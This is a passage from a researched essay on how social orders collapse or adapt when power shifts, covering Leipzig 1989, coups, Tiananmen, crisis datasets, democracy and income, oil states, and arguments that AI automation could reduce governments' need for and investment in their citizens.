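### The Monday demonstrations in Leipzig

East Germany is the best-documented case of a crowd growing as people learned what was safe. Since 1982 a small congregation had met on Mondays in Leipzig's St Nicholas Church to pray for peace. In January 1989 about 500 people marched through the city for freedom of speech and assembly, and police broke up the march and briefly detained 53, according to the Bundestag. Over the summer, tens of thousands of East Germans left for the West through Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia. On 4 September around 1,200 people gathered outside the church with banners calling for an open country (the figure is from the Deutschlandmuseum's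 *The SED hates Mondays!*; the SED was the ruling party). Two weeks later the police made arrests there.

On 25 September about 5,000 people marched along the ring road round the old city, and the surprised police did not step in, according to Runde Ecke Leipzig's *September 25, 1989*. The Local puts the crowd at about 8,000, and all these figures are estimates. Up to 20,000 people came on 2 October, when security forces tried to block the road, and about 70,000 on 9 October. The crowd grew to 120,000 the following Monday, according to DW's *Peaceful protest*, and to an estimated 250,000 on 23 October. It peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November.

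The crowd grew fastest before anyone knew that marching was safe. It quadrupled between 25 September and 2 October, then more than tripled again by 9 October, the most frightening day. In June, East Germany's parliament had publicly approved the Chinese army's killing of protesters in Beijing. A few days before the 9 October march, a Leipzig newspaper printed a letter from the commander of a workers' militia, who promised to defend socialism with weapons if necessary. Chronik der Wende's *Monday, 9. October 1989* records that people heard that day that hospitals had cleared entire wards, called in staff for the night and prepared extra blood. About 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting for the marchers.

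That afternoon the conductor Kurt Masur, a pastor, a cabaret artist and three local party secretaries wrote an appeal for calm, which the city broadcast over its loudspeakers. Because party secretaries had signed it, both sides could see that the local leadership was divided. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting party chief in Leipzig, had orders to stop the march, but he had not expected so many people. He telephoned Egon Krenz, the member of the national leadership responsible for security, who promised to call back. As the crowd came closer, Hackenberg and the police chief told their men to defend themselves but not to attack. Krenz called back about three-quarters of an hour later and approved their order. By then most of the marchers had gone round the ring road.

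Nine days later the party's leader, Erich Honecker, resigned and Krenz replaced him. On 9 November a party spokesman announced new travel rules at a press conference and mistakenly said they applied immediately. Thousands of East Berliners went to the crossing points. The guards had no instructions and could not disperse the crowd without shooting, so they opened the gates.

The political scientist Susanne Lohmann studied five cycles of Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, 42 in all, between 1989 and 1991. In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* she argues that the crowds revealed how bad the regime was. East Germans each knew something of its failures from their own factory or street, but could not tell whether others had seen the same. When 70,000 people marched despite the risk of being shot, those who had stayed at home learned how many shared their opinion. On this account, the size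 of a crowd matters less than whether it is larger than people expected, and people learn more from seeing ordinary citizens march than from seeing committed dissidents, whom everyone expects to turn out. Lohmann argues that turnout later declined because everybody already knew what the regime was like and could learn little from another march.

In Kuran's account, people join a march because a larger crowd makes them safer, while in Lohmann's they join because they learn something from the crowd's size. The growth of the Leipzig marches fits both accounts. Their decline fits Lohmann's, but people may also have stopped marching because they had got much of what they wanted. A survey of 1,300 Leipzig residents in late 1990 found that many believed their own participation had made a difference. This does not settle which explanation is right because, as Lohmann (1997) points out in *Why Did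 the East Germans Rebel?*, they already knew the revolution had succeeded.

She also denies that such people must have overestimated their influence. Suppose that a revolt by ten people succeeds if at least three take part, and that joining places a private burden on each person, somewhere between 0 and the full value of success. If each person joins whenever that burden is below 0.28 of the value of success, the chance that exactly two of the other nine join, making that person the decisive third, is also 0.28. Joining is then worthwhile for people who judge their influence correctly. But if each person expects all the others to stay at home, staying at home is the best choice. Lohmann admits that the turnout of hundreds of thousands, among whom one person hardly counts, is much harder to explain this way.

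### A bankrupt elite

The historian Stephen Kotkin thinks accounts like these focus on the wrong people. In *Uncivil Society* (2009), written with a contribution from Jan Gross, he argues that Poland was the only country in the region with a large organised opposition. Elsewhere, he says, the important group was the establishment, meaning the party officials, managers and secret police who ran the state. They had borrowed from the West to buy consumer goods and modern machinery, had failed to make exports good enough to repay the loans, and by 1989 no longer believed in the system they were defending. Kotkin compares the collapse to a run on a bank that was already insolvent. The book is an interpretive essay and does not test its argument.

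*Legitimation from the Top to Civil Society* (1991) also begins its explanation with the rulers but gives less weight to money. Communist leaders had justified their rule by a theory of history that Moscow endorsed. When Moscow stopped endorsing it, the leaders lost confidence in their right to govern.

Poland and Hungary support Kotkin's emphasis on the establishment, because their leaders began negotiating while the streets were still fairly quiet. They could offer more than a government about to fall could, and the Polish party got its guaranteed seats in return. In Leipzig, by contrast, the crowd grew fourfold while the police were still trying to stop it, and the divisions among local officials became public only when tens of thousands were about to march. Honecker wanted to use force and had the men to do it. It seems that the elite's loss of confidence made its orders hesitant, and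 that the crowds then turned this hesitation into a collapse.

In Romania, Nicolae Ceaușescu did not hesitate to use force. In December 1989 his forces fired on demonstrators in the city of Timișoara. The army repressed the uprising reluctantly until it realised that the regime could not be saved, according to *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania*, and then changed sides. More than 1,000 people died, most of them after Ceaușescu had fled the capital. The soldiers had come to expect him to lose, though their opinion of him had probably changed little that week.

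### Coups and what soldiers expect of each other

The political scientist Naunihal Singh makes that forecast the centre of his theory of coups in *Seizing Power* (2014). He argues that most officers care above all about not ending up on the losing side or fighting other units of their own army, so each tries to work out what the rest will do. He rejects the common ideas that coups are battles, which the side with more guns wins, or something like elections, in which officers back the side whose politics they prefer.

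Suppose a colonel values being on the winning side at 1 and being on the losing side at −5, and likes the president enough to value loyalty at an extra 0.5. If he thinks the coup has a chance p of winning, joining it is worth 6p − 5 and staying loyal is worth 1.5 − 6p, so he joins if p is above 0.54. If he had no preference for the president, he would join above 0.50. His political views hardly matter compared with his guess about what everyone else will do, and the plotters can change that guess without firing a shot, for instance by announcing on the radio that they have already won.

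Singh interviewed coup participants in Ghana and collected data on about 470 coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000, about half of which succeeded. Generals succeeded in about two-thirds of their attempts, middle-ranking officers in about two-fifths, and soldiers at the bottom in fewer than a third. Generals can call a meeting and present the coup to other commanders as settled. Middle-ranking officers have to seize a broadcasting station, and soldiers at the bottom have to do the same with little authority.

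The figures are consistent with Singh's theory but don't prove it. Generals also command more troops, which would help them if coups were battles. They may also be better at judging when an attempt will work, and the data don't include abandoned plots. The details of cases where the weaker force won, or where men with every apparent advantage lost, are stronger evidence.

### Moscow, August 1991

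The men who tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991 included the vice-president, the prime minister, the ministers of defence and the interior, and the head of the KGB, the security service. Gorbachev was due to sign a treaty on 20 August that would hand much of the central government's power to the republics. The KGB had also recorded him discussing with Boris Yeltsin, Russia's elected president, which of these men to dismiss after the signing. They still had power but would soon lose it, so they acted on the 18th and cut off Gorbachev's telephones at his holiday house in Crimea. The next morning they declared a state of emergency, and tanks drove into Moscow.

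The plotters then failed to convince the country that they had won. They did not arrest Yeltsin, who climbed on a tank outside the Russian parliament and called the takeover illegal. State television spent much of the day showing *Swan Lake*, but the evening news included pictures of Yeltsin and his appeal. At a televised press conference, Vice-President Gennady Yanayev's hands shook, and a young journalist asked him whether he understood that he had carried out a coup. Singh treats these broadcasts as decisive. Officers across the country saw the same pictures and knew that other officers were watching too, so each had reason to doubt that the rest would obey the plotters.

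Tens of thousands of people surrounded the parliament. The plotters planned to storm it on the night of 20 August, but the commanders of the paratroops, the interior ministry's troops and the KGB's assault unit, Alpha, consulted one another, and none wanted to go in first. Three young men died that night in a clash with armoured vehicles. On 21 August the defence minister ordered the troops out of the city.

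Officers were also cautious because soldiers had killed civilians in Tbilisi in 1989 and in Vilnius in January 1991, and the politicians in Moscow had then avoided responsibility. No one in August wanted to carry out an order that the plotters might later deny giving. Television therefore explains less of the coup's failure than Singh's account suggests, though this caution also depended on what each man expected others to do.

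The coup hastened the breakup of the Soviet Union, which it was meant to prevent. Ukraine's parliament declared independence on 24 August, and more than 90 percent of voters approved it in December. By the time Gorbachev resigned on 25 December 1991, every republic had left the union.

### Beijing, June 1989

China's leaders had faced the same danger two years earlier, and sent in the army just as Poland's first round of voting began. Students had occupied Tiananmen Square in Beijing since the spring, and on some days in May about a million people joined them, far more than ever marched in Leipzig. The leadership was divided too, with Zhao Ziyang, the head of the Communist Party, opposing martial law. When the first troops arrived on 20 May, residents surrounded their trucks, argued with them and gave them food, and the soldiers withdrew to the edge of the city. General Xu Qinxian, commander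 of the 38th Army, refused to lead his men in.

Deng Xiaoping, who controlled the military, then spent two weeks making sure commanders would expect one another to obey. He removed Zhao. The regional military commands publicly declared their support for martial law within days. He gathered troops from more than a dozen armies across the country, so no one commander's refusal could stop the operation. Their officers kept them away from residents and had them study the official account of the protests. A government with machine soldiers that could not refuse orders could have skipped these two weeks.

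On the night of 3 June the troops moved in with live ammunition and shot people who blocked their way. The government admitted to 241 deaths, including soldiers, while other estimates run from several hundred to several thousand. Some soldiers abandoned their vehicles, but no unit changed sides, and no rival leader appeared on television for them to join, as Yeltsin would in Moscow. Xu's own army led the advance from the west under another commander. A military court sentenced Xu to five years in prison.

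## What the historical cases share, and how often shifts in power end in collapse

The table compares the cases from Rome to Beijing. Its fifth column shows whether anyone could make a promise about the future that the other side had reason to believe.

| Case | Who gained or lost power | How fast | Whose cooperation the old order needed | Credible promise? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, 91–27 BC | Soldiers and generals gained, the Senate lost | Three years to the first march on Rome, six decades in all | The legions | Not until Augustus paid veterans out of taxes | The Republic collapsed |
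| England after 1348 | Peasants gained, lords lost | Two years of plague, then 150 years of bargaining | Tenants and labourers | The king broke his, but tenants could leave | Serfdom faded, the monarchy survived |
| Estonia after 1710 | Workers became scarce, but lords kept control | Two years | Other lords, who sent back runaways | Only among the lords | Lords demanded more forced labour |
| France, 1786–89 | Lenders, taxpayers and deputies gained, the king lost | Three years | Lenders, taxpayers and soldiers | No | Absolute monarchy collapsed |
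| Britain, 1830–32 | Manufacturing towns gained | Decades of growth, then two years of crisis | Taxpayers, savers and Parliament | Yes, seats and votes | Reform |
| Germany, 1930–33 | Parliament lost, the president's circle and then the Nazis gained | Three years | Soldiers, police and essential workers | No | Democracy collapsed |
| Eastern Europe, 1989 | Ruling parties lost Soviet backing | About a year | The Soviet army, local soldiers and police | Partly, in Poland | Communist rule ended |
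| Soviet Union, 1989–91 | The republics gained, Moscow lost | About two years | Army and KGB commanders | No | The state broke up |
| China, 1989 | Protesters gained, then lost | Seven weeks | Army commanders | Leaders offered no deal | The party kept power |

Wherever an order in the table collapsed, its leaders had lost the people who enforced their rules or could no longer be sure of them. Where soldiers obeyed, as in Britain in 1830 and China in 1989, the government could decide for itself what to concede. Some cases also involved promises that nobody believed, but these did not always bring an order down. Richard II, for example, kept his throne after breaking his word to the rebels of 1381.

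Rapid shifts in power lead to collapse less consistently than Powell's model would suggest. The Black Death changed the balance between English lords and peasants within two years, yet the social order adapted over the next 150 years instead of collapsing. One reason may be that the order didn't rest on a single bargain. Each lord could give up some labour services and fines and still keep his estate, whereas Louis XVI depended on one treasury and one army.

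The kind of group that gained power also varied. Outsiders gained it in Britain, but in Germany the president's own advisers pushed parliament aside. Rulers caused some of the shifts themselves, as Gorbachev did when he withdrew the Soviet guarantee.

### A larger sample of crises

These nine cases cannot show how often shifts in power end badly, because most of them are famous for ending dramatically. Books about collapse rarely discuss a Roman general like Scipio, who lost his command and went home. Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025) criticize research on crises in general for the same bias in *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*. To avoid it, they built the Crisis Database (CrisisDB), which extends Seshat, a databank on past societies, and covers 168 crises from prehistory to the industrial age.

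Seshat's researchers define a crisis as a period when unrest or failing institutions appear to be rising compared with earlier generations, and they record which of a list of consequences followed. For the abandonment of Cahokia, a city near modern St Louis, between 1200 and 1250, they list population decline and collapse as present, civil war and uprising as absent, and revolution as unknown.

About half the crises led to some kind of civil war, but only about 5 percent, or roughly eight cases, led to some kind of collapse, according to *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (FJehn 2024), a summary of an earlier draft. Half the crises lasted more than 22 years. Most brought no reforms that improved people's welfare or freedom, and severe crises brought no more reform than mild ones. Reform followed 65 percent of the crises that included an attempted revolution and 23 percent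 of the others. Some of that gap may reflect new rulers rewriting the rules after they won.

*Flattening the curve on societal crisis* (Hoyer, Francois and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief based on the same database, reports that the vast majority of crises ended in mass death, failed institutions, civil war or collapse. This is compatible with the 5 percent figure because it counts a much wider range of outcomes. Collapse of the kind the French monarchy suffered in 1789 must have followed more than 5 percent of crises, given how many became civil wars. But both findings describe crises, not all shifts in power. Shifts that people adjusted to quietly never entered the database, and mild crises in the distant past often left no record. The share of all power shifts that end in collapse is probably well below the share of crises that do, but nobody has counted the shifts.

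Hoyer and his colleagues also found that the consequences of crises were largely unpredictable and did not occur in regular combinations. Besides breakdown and reform, Hartley's *State Crisis Theory* (2024) adds a third possible outcome, entrenchment, in which the existing rulers tighten their hold, as the Estonian lords and the Chinese leadership did.

The policy brief *Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) examines four societies that avoided the worst outcomes of a crisis: early Republican Rome, England in the early and middle nineteenth century, Russia under Alexander II, and the United States around 1900. It concludes from these cases that governments should reduce inequality and build up their capacity to tax and administer, and that elites should give up some privileges before they are forced to.

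However, the researchers chose these cases because they turned out well. Calonne tried to tax the French nobility, and Gorbachev reformed more boldly than any Soviet leader in decades, but both their governments fell. Alexander II freed Russia's serfs in 1861, but revolutionaries killed him in 1881 and his grandson lost the throne in 1917. The brief's example of failure is Egypt, whose Mamluk rulers built monuments after the Black Death while their people went hungry. The Mamluk state still lasted until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

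### Income and the survival of democracies

For the years since 1950, researchers can count every democracy, including those that survived. Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, followed 101 democracies and 123 dictatorships in 135 countries up to 1990. Where income per head was below $1,000 (in 1985 dollars, adjusted for local prices), a democracy had a 12.5 percent chance of falling in any given year, which gave it an expected life of eight years. Between $1,000 and $2,000, the yearly risk was 5.7 percent. No democracy fell at an income above $6,055, which was Argentina's level in 1975 and is very roughly $18,000 in today's money. Thirty-two democracies spent a combined 736 years above that line. Democracies also fell more often after incomes had dropped (5.2 percent a year) than after they had grown (1.6 percent).

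Przeworski and Limongi suggest that people in rich countries have less to gain from seizing everything. An extra thousand dollars means less to someone who already lives well, and a fight destroys more wealth, which takes longer to rebuild. This makes losing an election easier to accept than risking a civil war.

Income was a much poorer guide to when dictatorships would fall. The communist governments of 1989 fell within months of one another, though their incomes per head ranged from about $4,100 in Czechoslovakia to more than $10,000 in East Germany. This suggests a common cause that lay more in Moscow than in their own economies. For the years between the wars, Przeworski and Limongi could only guess at incomes. They estimated $1,474 for Germany in 1933 and $1,974 for Finland in 1930. They count Finland as a democracy that fell, although its government put down the Mäntsälä revolt two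 years later.

The risk could be above zero even with no failures in 736 years. If it were 0.4 percent a year, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures in that time, and among 32 rich democracies, one would fail about every eight years.

The link between income and democracy disappeared in some later studies that compared each country with its own past to remove lasting differences such as colonial history. The political scientist Daniel Treisman found that the link returns when looking 10 to 20 years ahead instead of one to five. His estimates of yearly risk, published on the political science site Good Authority, put the chance of American democracy breaking down in 2016 below 1 in 3,000. Weimar Germany's estimated risk in 1932 was 78 times higher but still less than 1 in 38, and German democracy ended within about a year. A model like this can rank countries sensibly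 and still give a low risk just before a collapse.

Since then the danger in rich countries has come mostly from democratic backsliding, in which lawful officeholders dismantle checks on their power. *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), from the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which rates the world's governments, does not class the United States as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years. As Verfassungsblog points out, V-Dem still counts the country as an electoral democracy with free and fair elections, so Przeworski and Limongi's record stands in the narrow sense. Before this downgrade, Treisman argued that low incomes and young institutions explained almost all the recent decline in democracy around the world. *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, an article from the American teachers' union AFT, objects that such models fit the United States badly and blames inequality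 instead.

### Peaceful campaigns and their recent defeats

Leipzig was one of many places where unarmed crowds beat a government. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compares more than 100 nonviolent campaigns with more than 200 violent ones. According to Wikipedia's *Erica Chenoweth*, 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. The comparison probably makes peaceful methods look somewhat more effective than they are, because people may take up arms where a regime has left them no other way to resist, and a peaceful protest that fails in its first week is easy to leave out of the count.

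The advantage of nonviolent campaigns has shrunk. Waging Nonviolence (2017) reports Chenoweth's finding that they succeeded more than half the time between 1940 and 2010 but much less often from 2010 to 2016. Her Nonviolent Action Lab at Harvard says mass movements for democracy have lost about 90 percent of the time since 2010. That figure leaves out campaigns with other aims, so it is not strictly comparable with the 53 percent, but the difference in definition probably can't explain such a large drop.

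Chenoweth does not think greater brutality is the reason. Governments carried out mass killings against 23 percent of nonviolent campaigns and 68 percent of violent ones between 1955 and 2013, and such killings have become rarer. But according to Peace Science Digest, governments used smaller-scale lethal force against 92 percent of nonviolent campaigns after 2007, up from 80 percent before.

A crowd's ability to withhold work or spending may matter more than its size. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) reports Chenoweth's finding that strikes and boycotts often weaken a regime more than huge demonstrations do. The German unions' general strike of 1920, which defeated a coup within days, fits this finding.

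### Turchin's theory and his forecast

Peter Turchin, a biologist turned historian, thinks the pressures leading to a crisis are regular enough to measure in advance. His structural-demographic theory adopts Goldstone's three pressures (popular hardship, rivalry among elites and a state short of money) and links them all to what he calls the wealth pump. This is the process by which people use their wealth and influence to get more, for instance by lobbying for lower taxes on their assets, and pass the advantage to their children.

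Competition among elites can grow faster than the elite itself, because the number of top positions hardly changes. If 200 people want 100 offices, 100 are disappointed. If the number of candidates doubles to 400, the number disappointed triples to 300, and some of them have the money and education to lead a revolt. Turchin and his colleagues, like Goldstone, combine the pressures into a single number, the Political Stress Indicator. As it rises, serious unrest becomes more likely, although the theory does not predict what form it will take or how bad it will be. In farming societies, one full cycle of growth and breakdown takes two to three centuries, according to the review *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*.

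In 2010 Turchin forecast serious instability in the United States and western Europe around 2020. *Crises Averted*, which he co-wrote, calls the forecast "lamentably accurate". America had mass protests in 2020 and a riot at the Capitol in January 2021. But one success for a broad forecast is modest evidence. If the chance of unrest on that scale in a decade is 95 percent if the theory is right and 60 percent if it is wrong, a correct forecast multiplies the odds in the theory's favour by only about 1.6. The pandemic, which the theory did not predict, also added to the turmoil.

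Historians usually object that scoring a revolution as present or absent hides disputes about what happened and why. Statisticians worry about how few cycles there are to test. A country with 800 years of good records has three or four, and that many ups and downs can look like a regular pattern by chance. Turchin's group also uses different measures for different societies, such as wages for the United States and access to farmland for Qing China. This is a reasonable way to study history, but it allows researchers to choose whichever measure fits the theory. In 2021 Seshat researchers, including Turchin, retracted a *Nature* paper on the origins of moralising gods after critics showed that it had treated missing evidence of a belief as evidence that the belief was absent. They say a corrected analysis supports the same conclusion.

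The group's own data also weaken the case for the cycles. If states went through them, the cycles should usually end in a major crisis, but FJehn reports that this pattern does not appear in the 168 cases. The three pressures seem more useful as a checklist of weaknesses than as a way to predict when a crisis will come. They describe France in the 1780s well, but the timing of the 1989 revolutions depended on a decision in Moscow.

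### Were people better off after a collapse?

Luke Kemp, who studies catastrophic risks at Cambridge, asks who suffers when an order falls. His book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) covers several hundred states over 5,000 years. He calls these states Goliaths because they rested on domination. In a 2025 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, he argues that settlements tend to begin fairly equal, grow more unequal and hierarchical, and often become unstable once inequality is high.

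Kemp defines collapse as the sudden loss of hierarchical government, dense cities and much of the energy a society uses, according to a review in The Tyee (2025). This was a disaster for kings and priests, but many farmers stopped paying taxes and doing forced labour, and went on farming. Kemp cites skeletons that suggest people grew taller and healthier after the western Roman Empire fell.

Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* (2026) notes that almost everyone who lived through these events is missing from the record. Skeletons of people who grew up afterwards also cannot show how many died during the events themselves. Similarly, the Black Death raised wages only for the English labourers who survived it.

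Kemp expects a modern collapse to be worse for people than past ones were. Past collapses were regional, and people fought with swords or muskets. Today several states have nuclear weapons, economies depend on one another across the world, and a warming climate would make recovery harder. Most people could not go back to farming because they do not know how and have no land. The Soviet breakup gives his view some support. Life expectancy for Russian men fell from about 64 years in 1989 to under 58 in 1994, even though the new governments kept the power stations and hospitals running.

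### Four questions about a new force

The historical cases and the large datasets suggest four things to find out about a new technology, plague or army, but they cannot give the probability that it will bring down a social order.

1. Whose cooperation does the order need? The useful test is what would stop working if a group refused. Nearly all of Sulla's senior officers deserted him and his army marched anyway, while the German army of 1932 feared that railway and power workers could defeat it by staying at home.

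2. How fast is that changing? What counts is the speed compared with the time needed to make a new bargain. Manchester and Birmingham grew for decades before they got seats in Parliament, but East Germany's rulers had less than a year to adjust to the loss of Soviet protection.

3. Can the side that is gaining power bind itself? A promise is safer when the other side keeps some means of punishing whoever breaks it, such as votes, a strike, or another employer to go to.

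4. Can institutions adjust first? Britain's did in 1832, while Louis XVI made his offer too late. In Rome the state took over the payment of veterans' rewards only in AD 6, more than ninety years after Sulla's men had marched on the city.

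## Oil states and governments that no longer need workers

Several writers argue that states educate their people, care for the sick and hold elections largely because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and that AI could end this need. Oil states are the nearest thing to a test of this argument, because a government with enough oil to sell can fund itself without taxing its people much.

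Rulers had practical reasons to share power, according to the research reviewed in *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026). European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around the time of major wars, when governments needed many willing soldiers and higher taxes to pay for them. Employers came to need educated workers, which gave some of the rich a reason to back public schools. Von Knebel finds less evidence for the idea that elites gave way because they feared armed citizens, since countries where many people own guns are not noticeably more democratic. He also sees a gap in the argument about schools, because a factory owner who supported them would wait decades for the benefit and then share it with every competitor.

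### How automation could end the need

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in a 2021 essay, *Is Democracy a Fad?*, that democracy will probably recede within the next several centuries. States have existed for about 5,000 years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last 200 years. Other trends of that length have died out, including the spread of democracy in ancient Greece. He explains the recent rise with Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. Landowners feared extending the vote because a majority could divide up their estates. Industrialists had less to fear from voters, because a car factory is hard to divide and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Refusing workers the vote was also riskier for industrialists, since workers lived close together in cities, could stop production and could resist conscription.

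Automation would reverse both changes, so the rich would gain less from democracy and risk more. Owners would lose nothing from a strike if machines did the work, and machines might also put down protests. Most people would live on welfare payments, and voters would have good reason to demand more from the owners because taking it would do little damage to production.

Garfinkel thinks the historical record alone makes a major decline more likely than not, but he admits that the economic theories make the picture less clear. His historical argument also depends on a handful of examples. He mentions Christianity and Islam, whose spread has not reversed in well over a thousand years, and nobody has counted how often a trend that has lasted two centuries goes on to last ten.

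*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that states and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten whoever holds power, by voting or by revolting. Once AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, the state's revenue comes from AI companies and the firms that use their systems, and a new school no longer pays for itself. Governments and employers stop investing in people, who then have no income with which to press their demands. Parents might still want human teachers, but nobody with money would have a reason to pay for them.

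The name "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse than others. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out and oil states still need people for their armies and offices.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the public could lose power without anyone plotting against it. In the paper's account, the economy, culture and the state produce roughly what people want partly because people act deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. A larger reason is that these systems need human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably well and willing to take part. AI would gradually weaken this check. A firm that insisted on human managers would lose to one that let AI make decisions faster, and a state that insisted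 on human analysts would fall behind its rivals. The winning firms would then spend some of their profits on lobbying for looser rules, which would speed up the replacement of people.

Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income could backfire, because people would come to depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. Elections might continue while ministers relied on AI systems to propose and draft laws and to interpret existing ones. In the mildest outcome, people would stay comfortable but gradually lose influence. In the worst, they could not afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses would outbid them.

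Each link in this chain is plausible, but nobody has measured how strong any of them is. Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to start, such as tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) considers the worst outcome from the perspective of the rich. He presents it as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely event bad enough to plan for. A feudal lord needed a steward, a clerk, a blacksmith and people to grow his food, and living among them gave him obligations towards them, but an owner of capable robots might need nobody. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make household robots, which then grow its food and do its housework. The family no longer sells cars or pays wages, so the government loses the taxes on the factory's profits, payroll and sales just as more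 people need support. The family has no material reason to back a basic income and hardly ever meets the people who would receive it.

A complete retreat of this kind seems far-fetched even with excellent robots, because a family that makes everything itself gives up the advantages of trading with specialists. The loss of tax revenue is easier to believe, since multinational companies already move profits to places with low taxes.

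Carvalho also describes a feedback loop that could speed up the process. AlphaCode, a program from Google DeepMind, did about as well as the median contestant in coding competitions, and its 2023 successor beat 85 percent of contestants. Students who read this may decide that learning to code is pointless, which would make the next group of workers easier to replace even if the software stopped improving.

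### Oil and authoritarian rule

If these writers are right, governments whose income does not depend on their people should already be less democratic. Political scientists have looked for this effect in rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and tax their people little. In the usual theory, a ruler with oil money keeps taxes low, which gives people less reason to demand a say, and spends freely on supporters and police. Michael Ross tested this theory in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he adjusted for income and other influences. He estimated that a country as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale of democracy.

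Comparisons between countries can mislead, however. Few other industries grow under bad government, so oil makes up much of the economy, and bad government may also be the reason the country is a dictatorship. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to remove this problem by comparing each country with its own past, using data from as far back as 1800. They found no tendency for countries to become less democratic as their income from oil and minerals grew. Among 53 countries that relied on such resources, they judged that the resources had helped or made no difference in 45 and might have done harm in eight.

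Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data by period in *The Big Oil Change*. Before 1918, no country produced $100 of oil per head in a year (in 2007 dollars). Four did in 1949 and 49 did in 2006. Until the late 1960s, a few Western companies known as the Seven Sisters kept most of the profit from oil produced outside the West. In the 1970s governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to give them better contracts, while the price of oil soared. Most of the two centuries that Haber and Menaldo studied therefore came before rulers had much oil money to spend.

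Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, or five times the rate if producers are defined as countries with at least $500 of oil per head. The effect remained when Andersen and Ross compared each country with its own past and adjusted for changes that affected all countries in the same year. They also rejected Haber and Menaldo's interpretation of the 53 countries. Oil states did become slightly more democratic over time, but states without oil democratized much more, and that difference is the effect of oil.

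Andersen and Ross make a good case that oil's effect on democracy changed around 1980. But the Cold War ended in the same period and brought democracy to Eastern Europe, where few countries had much oil. Adjusting for the year does not remove the effect of an event that changed one region far more than others. Andersen and Ross's evidence is also mostly about dictatorships that stayed dictatorships, so it is a poor guide to whether a new source of income could bring down an established democracy, as Garfinkel and the others fear.

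The Seven Sisters period matters for AI too, because oil seems to have strengthened rulers only once the money reached them. Profits from AI would go first to a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, and Carvalho expects other governments to have trouble taxing those profits. A government without AI companies of its own could lose the taxes its workers pay and get little in return. It would be worse off than Saudi Arabia's government, and might need its people's cooperation more.

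### Norway, Venezuela and Oman

Norway had been independent and democratic for more than 60 years, apart from the German occupation, when drillers found a large oilfield off its coast in 1969. It already had capable officials, working courts and a press that watched both. The government later began saving its oil revenue in a fund, which was worth over $1.7 trillion in 2025, or more than $300,000 per inhabitant. It aims to spend no more than the fund's expected return each year. Norway is good evidence that strong institutions can handle a windfall. But the government still needs workers and taxes them heavily, so nobody knows how those institutions would cope if it no longer needed them.

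Venezuela's oil production took off in the 1920s under the dictator Juan Vicente Gómez, who used the revenue to pay his army and reward his friends. Yet the country became a democracy in 1958 and remained one for four decades, while oil paid for subsidies and public jobs that kept rival parties and their voters content. After oil income fell, the government raised the price of petrol in 1989. Riots broke out, and soldiers killed hundreds of people. In 1998 voters elected Hugo Chávez, a former officer who had led a failed coup.

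In December 2002 managers and workers at the state oil company went on strike to force Chávez out. Production collapsed, but soldiers and replacement workers slowly restored part of it, and Chávez dismissed about 18,000 employees. After that he controlled the oil revenue directly, and rising prices paid for popular social programmes while he and his successor, Nicolás Maduro, dismantled the checks on their power. The strikers had assumed the government could not manage without them, and they might have won if that had been true.

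Dictators with oil do not all neglect their people. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which each had a little over $8,000 of resource income per head between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threat each ruler faced. Sultan Qaboos of Oman came to power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south and had good reason to win people over.

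Oman's example supports the view that rulers look after people they fear as well as people they tax. It also suggests that rulers could become less generous if they stopped fearing their people. A government that could detect and stop a revolt with machines would have less reason to look after its people as Oman's did.

### What the US Treasury would lose

The United States is far from being a rentier state. In fiscal year 2025, the federal government collected about $5.2 trillion, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Individual income taxes supplied about 51 percent, and payroll taxes, which fund Social Security pensions and part of Medicare, supplied about 33 percent. Corporate income tax supplied 9 percent, and tariffs and smaller taxes made up the rest.

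Suppose AI took over enough work to turn half of all labour income into capital income, while the size of the economy and tax rates stayed the same. Payroll taxes fall on labour, and a reasonable guess is that three-quarters of individual income tax does too. Taxes on labour therefore supply about $71 of every $100 of federal revenue ($33 from payroll taxes and $38 from income tax), and halving labour income would remove about $35.50 of that.

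The Treasury gets some of this back by taxing the new capital income, but at a lower rate than it taxes pay. American workers earn roughly $15.5 trillion a year, including benefits, so the federal government collects about 24 cents of each dollar. Corporate tax takes about 11 cents per dollar of corporate profit. Taxes on dividends and share sales add only a few cents more, partly because many shares belong to pension funds and foreigners who pay little or nothing. At 15 cents per dollar, the Treasury recovers about $22 of the lost $35.50.

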